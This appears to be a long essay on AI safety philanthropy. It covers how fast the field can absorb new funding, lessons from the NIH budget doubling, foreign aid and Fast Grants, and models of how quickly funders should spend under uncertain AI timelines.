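If the workforce kept growing at 26–40% a year, it would be 1.6 to 2 times as large in 2026 as in 2024. Spending in the example grows 2.8-fold, so spending per person would rise by roughly 40–75%. Grantees could spend the extra money on computing and pay, which would explain how spending can grow faster than staff for a year or two. The workforce may also have started to grow faster.

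The paper counts look much more encouraging. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The study was meant to show how rarely safety research deals with racism against Black people, but its counts are useful here because they cover 69,290 papers and use the same method for every year.

Silva gave a language model the title and abstract of each paper and had it sort them into four groups: safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. Safety meant work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The model kept uncertain cases as candidates for the safety group. A second model then checked the candidates more closely and kept those for which safety was at least as important as the paper's other aims. Of the 3,172 candidates from the six years, 2,182 remained.

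A third model, from a different developer, agreed with 98% of the decisions about which papers to keep after the first step, but only 85% of those at the second. One author checked 34 of the second-step disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. The exact counts are therefore somewhat uncertain, but an error of this size could not produce a 38-fold increase.

Part of that increase comes from growth in machine learning, as the ten conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Safety's share of those papers also rose about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

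Philanthropy can't have paid for most of the growth in safety papers. Their number rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, the year in which Coefficient thinks it spent too slowly. Conferences accept papers months after the work is done, so the grants Coefficient made in 2025 contributed little even to that year's total. Few of the 2026 papers at two leading conferences had a known link to safety organisations or funders. Most authors probably relied on university salaries, company jobs or ordinary science grants, and the sudden success of language models may have drawn many of them to the subject.

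Paper counts are also a poor measure of useful safety work. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's total. Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with control, scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risks, which are among the subjects that safety funders care about most. Silva also counted general insights into how small "toy" models work as safety research, although the researchers may not have had catastrophe in mind.

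The count leaves out much of what funders pay for. It excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, so it would miss the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face hack, as well as a briefing that persuades a minister to test a model. A funder who tried to maximise the number of conference papers would probably cut some of the field's most useful work.

### Did the quality of grants fall?

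The funding record rules out some simple accounts of the field's limits. Annual commitments to AI safety clearly aren't capped at a few hundred million dollars. Coefficient's commitments have outpaced its hiring, although its staff across all causes grew by nearly half in 2024 and it planned to hire about 70 more people in 2026. Giving trusted people a budget isn't enough either, since more than half of the FTX regrantors had made no grants after several months.

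Explaining why commitments could grow so quickly is much harder. One possibility is that good projects had gone unfunded for years. The 2023 rise in the funding standard supports this, as does the technical team's view that its grants did about as much good per dollar in 2025 as in 2024. The field may also have become better at using money, because more capable models make experiments more informative and earlier grants trained people who can now lead projects.

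Coefficient might instead be making weaker grants than before, now that it investigates them less. It denies that it is moving money for its own sake and says it still turns down many good proposals. But it also says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". If so, another doubling of grants would have to pay for something other than extra staff, or go to less capable people.

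An independent evaluation of past grants could help settle this, but none seems to be public. The Future Fund came close to making one possible. Its reviewers had scored the applications to its open call, and it had chosen partly at random who would receive a regranting budget. In a comment on the June update, Parker Whitfill suggested waiting a few years and then comparing projects that had just passed the cut-off with those that had just missed it. The two groups should have been similar apart from the grant, so a difference in their results would show what the money had added. The team planned a fuller review in October 2022, but FTX collapsed in November, before some of the grants had been paid.

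The closest thing to a systematic evaluation is the ranking Open Philanthropy made after the collapse, though its own staff did the ranking and relied heavily on intuition. Open Philanthropy never published it. Several grantees, including the research group Rethink Priorities, offered to let their ranking be published even if it was poor. Other commenters thought that contacting over a hundred grantees and handling their objections would take too much senior staff time and might damage relationships.

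Coefficient could now repeat the exercise with outside judges, mixing grants from 2024 and 2026. If the newer grants ranked much lower, the field would be closer to its limit than it appears from the totals. The judges would have to start with early signs, such as each group's hires and publications, because Redwood's money is meant to last until 2028 and Epoch's until 2029.

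## What rapid funding growth did in other fields

Economists' studies of sudden funding increases in other fields give some idea of what AI safety can expect. The best-documented case is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, whose budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. Critics say it grew too fast, although the increase averaged only about 14% a year. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is on course to more than triple in 2026, but the extra $1.2 billion is less than a tenth of what the NIH added. AI safety therefore needs far fewer new people and can recruit them from much larger fields.

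### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH's budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Growth then almost stopped, with a 3% rise in 2004 and none in 2007, while research costs kept climbing. By 2007 the NIH could pay for about 11% less research than at its peak.

*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) used NIH records to trace the effects of rapid funding growth. The table covers the NIH's standard grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory.

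| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people who had never won one | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Their success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous winners | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Grants awarded to both groups | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |

In 2006 the NIH awarded fewer of these grants than it had before the doubling. One reason is that the grants had become larger. Between 1997 and 2003 the average award for a new project rose by 59%, to about $345,000, while the number of such awards rose by only 30%. Inflation explains some of the increase in size, but far from all of it.

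Scientists also applied more often when money became scarce, because they feared having to close their laboratories. By 2007 a successful new project took 2.1 submissions on average, up from 1.7 in 2003. Each extra attempt could delay a project by perhaps a year, and scientists busy rewriting their own proposals had less time to review other people's.

Young researchers suffered most. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs, who have a doctorate and work on temporary contracts under a senior scientist. Much of the increase came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* explains that training a PhD takes years, so laboratories that wanted to expand quickly had to hire people who already had one. When the growth stopped, these postdocs competed for very few permanent posts. Freeman and Van Reenen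 expected no more than 20–30% of them to get academic research jobs, compared with about three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s.

The doubling did not cause all of this, as the number of postdocs had been rising quickly since the early 1980s. Many of those who left universities also kept doing research. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed people who began fellowships between 1992 and 1994 and found that more went into industry than into tenured research posts.

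The competition lasted long after the boom. Over the five years to 2003, about 60,000 people applied for NIH research project grants and 27,500 won at least one, according to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*. Over the five years to 2015, nearly 90,000 people applied and still only 27,500 won. The share of applicants who won a grant therefore fell from 46% to about 31%. The opinion piece *The writing on the wall* partly blames universities, which built laboratories and hired people whose salaries depended on future grants.

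The effect of the extra money on scientific output is less clear. The number of American biomedical papers kept growing at about its old rate, and biomedicine's share of all American science papers didn't rise. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published. But scientists who missed could try again or find another funder, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened if the whole budget had been smaller. Paper counts also don't measure quality. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects mixed and recommends that any future doubling include money for experiments and evaluation.

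Freeman and Van Reenen think steadier growth would probably have produced more research for the same money. Their argument assumes that disruption grows faster than expansion, for example with the square of the number of laboratories opened in a year. Opening five laboratories in one year would then cause 25 units of disruption, compared with 5 for opening one a year for five years. However, the slow plan produces much less research at first. If each laboratory works from the day it opens, the slow plan gives six laboratory-years of work in the first three years, compared with 15 for the fast plan.

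A government that will want research for decades can accept a slow start, but a funder who expects transformative AI in three years may prefer a rapid increase, provided the disruption mainly costs money and doesn't take up the time of the few people who can supervise. Freeman and Van Reenen themselves accept in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology) that sharp increases are sometimes better.

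The NIH had some advantages that AI safety lacks. Its money went to universities that already had laboratories, payrolls and experienced supervisors, and it could draw on trained biologists worldwide. AI safety can recruit from a large pool of machine learning researchers, but most would have to learn new questions, and few organisations are ready to employ them. But philanthropists can hold some money back for a bad year, whereas the NIH generally had to spend each year's budget within the year, as *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* explains.

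That makes one of Freeman and Van Reenen's proposals easier to adopt in AI safety. They suggest adding a small amount to each research grant to build a fund that supports researchers when spending levels off. For a safety group with 20 staff who cost $200,000 a year each, covering six months of staff costs would take $2 million. Setting that money aside would delay its use, which matters on short timelines, but it would protect the staff if another funder collapsed as FTX did.

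### When extra money goes into pay

A funder can double its research spending and get much less than twice as much research, because some of the money raises the pay of people who would have done research anyway. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that when the US government spent more on research, the pay of American scientists and engineers rose significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did a lot of defence work.

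*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a column in the magazine Forbes ASAP, says that the study covered 1968 to 1994 and that civil, mining and chemical engineers got no such raise. Their work had little to do with defence, so this contrast supports Goolsbee's explanation. A general boom in engineering would probably have raised their pay too.

Goolsbee concluded that a "significant fraction" of the extra spending went into wages, and that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30–50% too high. If they are 50% too high, a programme that seemed to buy 150 units of extra research bought only 100. According to the Forbes ASAP column, most of the money went into higher salaries, which is a stronger claim than Goolsbee makes in the paper's abstract.

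For example, a hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers who earn $200,000 each, and funders double its salary budget from $200 million to $400 million. The resulting number of researchers depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is roughly the percentage by which that number rises when pay rises by 1%. If e is the same at every level of pay, doubling the budget multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(e/(1+e)).

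| Time since the increase | Elasticity (e) | Researchers | Average pay | Extra spending per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 0 | 1,000 | $400,000 | Nobody added |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 1,149 | $348,000 | $1.3 million |
| 5 years | 1 | 1,414 | $283,000 | $480,000 |
| 15 years | 4 | 1,741 | $230,000 | $270,000 |

After a year, spending on the field has doubled, but the field has only 15% more researchers. Employers are mostly bidding for the same people, because nobody can finish a doctorate in a few months. Later, some students train for the field and some people switch from other jobs because of the higher pay. As they arrive, employers compete less for researchers and pay falls towards its old level.

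The later rows assume that new people can get training and that they expect the money to last. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised American policy for paying companies to hire more scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them. In AI safety, a funder who offers higher salaries without paying for mentors could make the same mistake.

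Wages may also take a long time to settle. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covered part of researchers' wages through the tax system. They estimated that a 10% increase in the share covered (from 20% to 22% of the wage, for example) raised pay by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. If new researchers had quickly brought pay down, the long-run figure should have been smaller. But the data covered only 1997 to 2004, which may be too short a period for higher pay to draw many people into research careers.

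The wage effect in AI safety will probably vary a lot by job. The American government funded a large part of the country's research, so it could hardly expand without bidding against everyone else. AI safety employs a small share of the world's machine learning engineers, and their pay depends mostly on AI companies. A safety group that pays the going rate can hire more of them without moving the market much. There are far fewer senior safety researchers, so for the next year or two their supply probably looks more like the top rows of the table. A safety funder buys too little computing to affect its price.

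Higher pay at one organisation also raises costs at others. Goolsbee found that government spending made research more expensive for companies that got no government money, so they did less of it. In AI safety, a small nonprofit may have to match the salaries at a group with a $160 million grant. Crowding out would sometimes be welcome, though, because drawing an engineer away from making AI more powerful may itself be a benefit.

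Funders could easily measure how much of their money goes to raises by asking each grantee for its staff count and average pay before and after a large grant. If payroll has doubled and the staff has grown by 15%, most of the grant has gone to raises.

### How much aid a country can use

Aid economists have tried to measure absorptive capacity, often by fitting a curve to the relationship between aid and economic growth across many countries. If the curve bends downwards, its peak is the saturation point, beyond which more aid does no further good.

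Suppose the fitted curve is 0.2A − 0.004A², where A is aid as a percentage of national income and the result is extra growth in percentage points. The curve peaks when aid reaches 25% of income. A donor with a minimum standard of cost-effectiveness should stop earlier, for example at 12.5% if each dollar has to do at least half as much good as the first. The peak is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Replacing 0.004 with 0.003 moves it to 33%.

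Such estimates are hard to trust, partly because donors favour small countries, so the observations at the high end come from unusual places. In 2000, aid came to 75% of national income in São Tomé and Príncipe and less than 1% in India, according to Clemens and Radelet. Donors also send large sums after wars and natural disasters, which themselves affect growth. Mozambique received aid worth nearly 60% of its economy in the early 1990s, just after its civil war, and has grown strongly since. That seems to contradict a saturation point of 25%, but peace may explain much of the growth.

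Economists disagree about whether aid raises growth in general, a controversy that *Aid and Growth* (Radelet, Clemens and Bhavnani, 2004) traces back to Milton Friedman's criticisms in 1958. They therefore can't know very precisely at what level aid stops raising growth. The method can't work for AI safety, because there is only one field to observe and no accepted measure of its progress.

The reasons countries struggle to use aid are more useful to a safety funder than the estimated limits. Clemens and Radelet point out that aid projects can hire away a government's best staff, and that a new programme may need more time from senior officials than they have. They also blame donors, who often make hundreds of official visits a year to a poor country, sometimes over a thousand, and who each have their own rules and reporting requirements. A country's apparent inability to use aid can therefore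 be a problem that donors created.

AI safety could easily repeat this as new donors arrive. If eight donors each ask a small group for 20 hours of work, which is what a Coefficient investigation takes, one of the group's leaders loses four working weeks. Shared applications and reports would save most of that time. ESID's *The Absorptive Capacity Limit* notes that a recipient can use more aid when donors make their procedures less demanding.

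New money can also change what existing donors do. If America gives a country $300 million more and other donors give $100 million less in response, the country gains only $200 million. Clemens and Radelet looked at every case since 1960 in which American aid rose by more than 10% of a country's income within five years. In countries with a recent war, other donors usually gave more as well. Elsewhere they may have given slightly less, but that pattern could be due to chance. In AI safety, donors who take the same advice could all add money to the same few groups, and Coefficient could then help most by moving its own grants elsewhere.

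*The Millennium Challenge Account* (Clemens and Radelet, 2005) found that countries that had used foreign aid well had needed steady, moderately large support for decades. It called the hope that a brief push could set off rapid development "probably wishful thinking". But donors to poor countries hope to start growth that will continue without aid, while AI safety funders with short timelines need useful work only for the next few years. A brief push in AI safety could therefore succeed even if it left no lasting institutions.

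### Fast Grants and scientists who were ready to start

Money can help quickly when the researchers are already in place. For example, in April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison launched Fast Grants, which gave scientists between $10,000 and $500,000 for work on COVID-19. They raised more than $50 million from donors including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, according to Fortune (2023).

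*What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021), written by the founders, describes how the programme worked. They launched it about ten days after having the idea. Applying took under half an hour, and 4,000 serious applications arrived within a week. In the first round, scientists got a decision within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks, because by then the obvious projects had begun and reviewers needed to look at earlier results. In 2020 the programme made over 260 grants, averaging roughly $190,000 each.

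Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, assessed more than 6,000 applications. Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which comes to four to eight minutes of reviewing per application. Each funded project had at least three reviewers but needed strong support from only one or two of them. The programme gave out at least $62,000 per hour of reviewing, more than three times as much as the hypothetical AI safety grantmaker who assesses new proposals.

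When the founders later surveyed recipients, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. Recipients have reasons to overstate a grant's effect to its funder, and the founders suspected that most would have found money eventually. Their best guess was that the programme had sped up some important work by perhaps six months.

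Some of the results were useful almost immediately. A team at Yale showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs, which were in short supply. Fast Grants also helped laboratories increase American tracking of new virus variants roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. The programme paid for several drug trials in the United States, but very few took place, mostly because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. AI safety groups can face similar delays when they wait for access to new models.

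The programme could move this fast because it funded established scientists. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* limited applications to scientists who ran an academic laboratory, were already working on a COVID-19 project and could produce something helpful within six months. They had staff, equipment and years of training, and many needed only money to continue. Their university jobs also let them accept a single grant without risking their careers. The Future Fund's open call, by contrast, asked people to propose ambitious new projects, and its team had to judge whether each applicant could build one.

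COVID-19 researchers also had clearer measures of success than AI safety researchers do. A laboratory can find out within weeks whether a saliva test works by comparing it with a swab test. A safety researcher who claims to have found a model's hidden aims may have no comparable way to check. Reviewers working quickly would therefore have more trouble choosing the best safety projects and finding out afterwards whether they had chosen well.

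Public agencies can also act quickly if they have a procedure ready. The US National Science Foundation made almost all its pandemic grants in 2020 through two existing programmes that use only internal reviewers. These programmes usually pay in less than a month, while a federal science grant normally takes 9 to 12 months, according to IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*. They cap grants at $200,000 or $300,000, which limits the cost of a mistake. Horizons' *In brief* reports that France's national research agency chose 44 of 270 proposals in three days and confirmed the funding two weeks later.

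A safety funder could run a similar call for people who already lead a machine learning laboratory or a safety team and can finish a project within six months. This would suit extra experiments, computing and attempts to reproduce important findings, but would do little for subjects that hardly anyone works on yet, such as treaty verification.

Even in the pandemic, fast funding could not replace earlier research. The founders of Fast Grants say it did not affect when the vaccines arrived. The vaccines relied on decades of basic science, including NIH-funded work before 2020 that gave developers a stable form of the virus's spike protein. AI safety has had far less time to build such knowledge, so some of its most important problems may not yet have a partial solution that a quick grant could complete.

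## How fast to spend when the deadline is unknown

A funder with more money than AI safety can use this year has three options. It can pay for work now, such as more experiments at an existing group. It can pay to enlarge the field's capacity, for example by training researchers who will become useful in a year or two. Or it can keep the money invested and decide later. Funders can't plan backwards from the arrival of transformative AI because nobody knows when it will happen, so they need a rate of spending that works reasonably well whether it happens in 2027 or 2040.

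Saving money lets it grow and gives the funder time to learn more about what works, but limited absorptive capacity makes it very wasteful to save everything for the final year, even for a funder who knows which year that is. Suppose the useful work done in a year is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so that doubling the spending adds 23%. If $1 billion produces one unit of work, a funder who spends $1 billion in each of the last four years gets 4 units. One who spends the whole $4 billion in the final year gets 4^0.3, or about 1.5 units. Doubling the money through investment first raises this only to 1.9 units. The money would have to grow about 25-fold for waiting to produce as much work as steady spending.

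Spending all $4 billion in the first year also produces only 1.5 units. Limited capacity therefore favours spreading the money out, but the funder still has to decide over how many years.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed the exponent of 0.3 for their model of this decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder has stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I). Research includes knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that the funder controls. Influence is the funder's degree of control over how others develop AGI, for example through personal contacts or policy.

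With their best guesses filled in, the three stocks change as follows, where x and y are the millions of dollars a year that the funder spends on research and influence:

- Money: dM/dt = rM − x − y
- Research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: dI/dt = c·y^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25I

The money grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents on x and y represent limited absorption. Doubling yearly spending on research produces 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence.

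Both stocks also lose value over time. Research goes out of date at 3% a year, so a finding keeps about 91% of its value after three years. Influence fades at 25% a year, because a company that listens to the funder may fall behind its competitors, and only 47% of it remains after three years. Existing influence makes further influence easier to gain, hence the term I^0.3, but influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. The factor c reflects this competition. It was 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and it eventually falls to 0.02, when influence costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

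Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ). The constant γ sets how much research matters compared with influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Cook and Corlouer chose ρ = 0.3, which makes research and influence partial substitutes. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), where l sets how steep the curve is and S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance.

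In the medium-difficulty case, the chance of success is 10% if AGI arrives immediately. Ten more units of preparedness raise it to 23%, the next ten to 45% and the next ten to 69%, after which the gains shrink. In the hard case, the chance starts at 4%, and the first ten units raise it only to about 6%.

To score a spending plan, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and add up the results. They also discount later years by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work pointless. A computer searches for the plan with the highest score. The table gives the approximate average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

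| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. At the highest rate in the table, funders would spend about $1.4 billion of the $4 billion starting capital in the first year.

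The hard row varies most because the curve is S-shaped. When safety is hard, a little spending achieves almost nothing, and the funder needs a lot of preparedness to reach the steep part of the curve. With decades to go, the funder can save up for this. With only a few years, saving doesn't have time to pay off, so the funder spends quickly and hopes to reach the steep part anyway.

The exact spending rate matters less than avoiding a very low one. With a median deadline of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best plan does 39% better than spending 4% a year. But a funder that spends whatever its investments earn, keeping its capital constant, usually does 5–15% worse than the best plan.

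Cook later ran the model with randomly drawn inputs to find a spending rate that works well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was much lower, 4–6% a year. If the funder could change its rate in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. Cook warned that this test used few samples. The results are a better guide for a funder with no view about timelines than for one who expects AGI soon.

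### What diminishing returns do to the best rate

Cook and Corlouer also varied the exponents. When they halved their best-guess exponents, doubling research spending added only 11% to the research produced, and the best plan was to spend more slowly. When they raised the exponents 50% above their best guess, doubling added 37%, and the best plan was to spend faster. A funder who fears an early deadline can buy a lot of work quickly only if the field can use large sums well. Otherwise, the funder gains little by hurrying and does better to spread the money out.

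However, the model holds the exponents constant. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders seemed to lack both staff to assess grants and projects that could grow, and that grantmakers could improve this by starting new projects. The funder should save more for later if capacity grows by itself, for example because universities train more machine learning researchers, but should spend more now if capacity grows only because somebody pays for it. The main model can't represent the second case, because with their best-guess values, research spending today never makes next year's spending more effective.

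Their alternative model comes closer. It gives the funder a stock of capacity (people, skills, trust and money) that grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. The funder can use up capacity on direct work, which soon loses its value. If the median deadline is 2030, the best plan uses 5–10% of capacity a year on direct work. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it uses at most about 3%.

These low rates depend on the assumptions that capacity grows very fast whether or not anyone funds its growth, and that AGI is very unlikely in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer point out that a higher probability of AGI in those years would raise early spending. Under these plans, direct work peaks after the single most likely year of AGI's arrival, which would be a strange policy for a funder who thinks AGI will probably arrive in 2027.

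### The fire alarm

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a "fire alarm" is a period just before AGI in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of its remaining money on last-minute work. This could happen if, for example, a cautious company built AGI first and held it back until a less cautious competitor caught up. Cook and Corlouer guessed that such a period would last about half a year.

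Money might do less good than usual during the alarm, because people may panic and the most useful work may take place inside secure laboratories closed to outsiders. Or it might do more good, because everyone would know what AGI looks like and more people would take the danger seriously. Cook expected money to do much less for research and lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05.

Even so, spending 10% of the money during a six-month alarm raised the funder's score by 36%, and spending 20% during a year-long alarm raised it by 56%. Including the alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected. When Cook later described the test with random inputs, he wrote that leaving out the alarm would probably raise the rate, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

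The size of these gains also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. With money in millions, spending $800 million a year during the alarm produces 800^0.05 = 1.4 units of research, far less than the usual 800^0.3 = 7.4. With money in billions, the figures would be 0.8^0.05 = 0.99 and 0.8^0.3 = 0.94, so research during the alarm would be slightly more productive than usual. The rates in the table don't have this problem because they are for the case without an alarm.

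A six-month alarm would come too late for most new organisations, since the lead time in the first section's example is nine months. Money held back until then could only help people who were already working, or buy them computing power. A funder who plans to keep a reserve for the alarm therefore has to make sure beforehand that someone will be able to use the money.

### What has changed since 2022

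Cook said he had thought about each input for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Several of the inputs have since changed a lot. He estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, of which at least $4 billion was for AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed about five weeks later. With less money, the best plan in the model is to spend more slowly.

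The expected windfall has the opposite effect. If a tenth of the roughly $400 billion in new charitable assets went to AI safety, the field would have $40 billion, ten times as much as in the model. With that much money, the best spending rate is much higher and the funder's score roughly doubles, because the funder can move quickly to the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

But 35% of $40 billion is $14 billion a year, about eight times what all safety funders are expected to give in 2026. With an exponent of 0.3, eight times the spending produces only 1.9 times as much new research. The real increase could be even smaller at first, since the model has no delay between paying for research and getting it. A nine-month lead time has the same effect as a deadline nine months earlier.

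Timelines have also become shorter. The 2030 column put the median date eight years ahead, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If a funder spends 35% of its money a year while its investments grow by 20%, it still has more than 60% of the original amount after three years. A funder that was certain of a three-year deadline and had no use for money afterwards would do better to spend a third of its money in the first year, half of the rest in the second and the remainder in the third.

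Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was probably that it leaves out research other people would do anyway. If universities and AI companies do a lot of safety research, the funder's own money matters less, however fast it is spent. The model also assumes that AI progress doesn't make safety research easier. If AI tools will make researchers far more productive next year, the funder has a reason to save some money until then. Cook and Corlouer didn't expect this to change their results much, but it probably matters more than they thought, because AI systems now do much more research than they did in 2022.

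### Why Dickens got a much lower rate

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model by Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about the timing of philanthropy. With a median date ten years away, the best plan was to spend about 5% a year for the first decade, compared with 25–35% in Cook and Corlouer's 2030 column. With a median of around 2050, the rate peaked at 3%, and with a median a century away, the funder spent nothing for the first 50 years.

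The two models use similar dates in their short-timeline cases, so most of the difference must come from elsewhere. Dickens assumed that leftover money is still valuable if AGI turns out to be friendly, and set its value equal to the logarithm of the remaining capital. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a funder in this model never wants to spend everything. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. Cook and Corlouer also gave leftover money no value.

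Dickens made two other assumptions that are poorly suited to short timelines. His funder chooses a spending rate only once a decade, so the model can't show whether most of the money should go out in the first two years. The funder can also turn any amount of money into research instantly, which makes a late burst of spending look better than it would be in a field with too few supervisors. Dickens knew that this was unrealistic. He wanted to check whether shorter timelines call for faster spending at all, and he found that they do.

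Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, used a simpler approach to decide how quickly to give away his own donor-advised fund. He assumed that his money would not matter after the "singularity", and that if he knew the date he would give the same amount every year until then. He saw no clear reason to favour early or late gifts, because early gifts can have effects that compound, but he will be better informed when he makes later ones.

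If the deadline is equally likely to be five or ten years away, Dickens would spread half of the money evenly over five years and the other half evenly over ten. That means giving 15% of the starting sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. In general, the share to give in year T is the sum of p(t)/t over every possible deadline t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability of that deadline.

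A funder with shorter timelines can use the same rule. If it assigns a 50% chance to a deadline in two years, 30% to four years and 20% to ten, it should give 34.5% of its money in each of the first two years, 9.5% in each of the next two, and 2% in each of the last six. Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, because a late deadline becomes more likely with each year that passes.

With a median timeline of seven years, Dickens's new model starts by spending about 20% a year. It leaves out investment returns, which a commenter considered a serious omission because some funds that invest in AI might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that investments that have done unusually well for a few years tend not to keep doing so, and that he normally assumes 5%. Even with very high returns, a larger sum is of limited use if the field can't absorb it in time, as in the $4 billion example.

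### Whether money will matter afterwards

Will MacAskill of Forethought thinks big donors should keep most of their money until the intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises his conversation about this with his colleague Tom Davidson. MacAskill thinks AI investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold. He also thinks funders should not treat AGI as a deadline, because once AI systems can replace human workers, donors can buy as much labour as they need without hiring anyone.

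If he is right, the exponent in the earlier example would rise sharply just when the donor had the most money. Even if the exponent stayed the same, waiting would be worthwhile with more than 25-fold growth, so 100-fold growth would be enough but 10-fold would not. MacAskill also worries that his argument could fail if giving well at large scale requires real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

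In a draft that Forethought had shared, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) replied for Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund preferred 30–50%, which is about 9–15% a year and still slower than Cook and Corlouer's rates for a 2030 median.

Carol N argues that future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as a waiting donor's. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until that $1 billion grows to $10 billion, others might be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share would be 1%. This is a good point about any cause that the new donors will support. But the calculation assumes that these donors will spend $100 billion a year even before the tenfold growth. That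 matches Ransohoff's upper estimate for all causes combined, and many neglected safety projects may get little of it.

Manifund also argues that early grants start organisations and let funders practise and learn what works, all of which takes time. Carol N suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's regranting programme as one way to spend a large sum at once. The programme's 2025 cycle had a budget of $2.1 million, so spending $100 million would require the kind of rapid growth that early practice is meant to make easier.

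Zvi, the SFF evaluator, goes further than Manifund and thinks donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible. He argues that later donations will achieve much less, because by then humanity will either have lost control or have plenty of funding. As Carol N points out, part of this disagreement is about values. MacAskill believes the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so he cares a lot about choosing among them. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has much less reason to wait, because money can't prevent one that has already happened.

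Keeping money in AI shares also carries the risk of a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported that Claude had estimated 10%, but thought the true chance might be higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding is worth less if AI progress stalls. This offers some reassurance to funders who care only about short timelines, but not to those who also plan for long ones.

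### Which work is worth more early

The best time to spend also depends on the kind of work. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, described "nearsightedness". People see distant threats less clearly than near ones, so someone who works on a threat decades ahead may study the wrong danger or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. The same work could be worth much more if done later, with better information and tools.

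Ord listed four reasons to do some things early:

- Changing course: the sooner a field finds out that it is working on the wrong problem, the less effort it wastes.
- Self-improvement: people and organisations can use a new skill for longer if they learn it earlier.
- Growth: an early recruit can recruit others, so an hour spent on building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later.
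- Serial depth: some research consists of steps that people can only do one after another, so extra researchers at the end don't help much.

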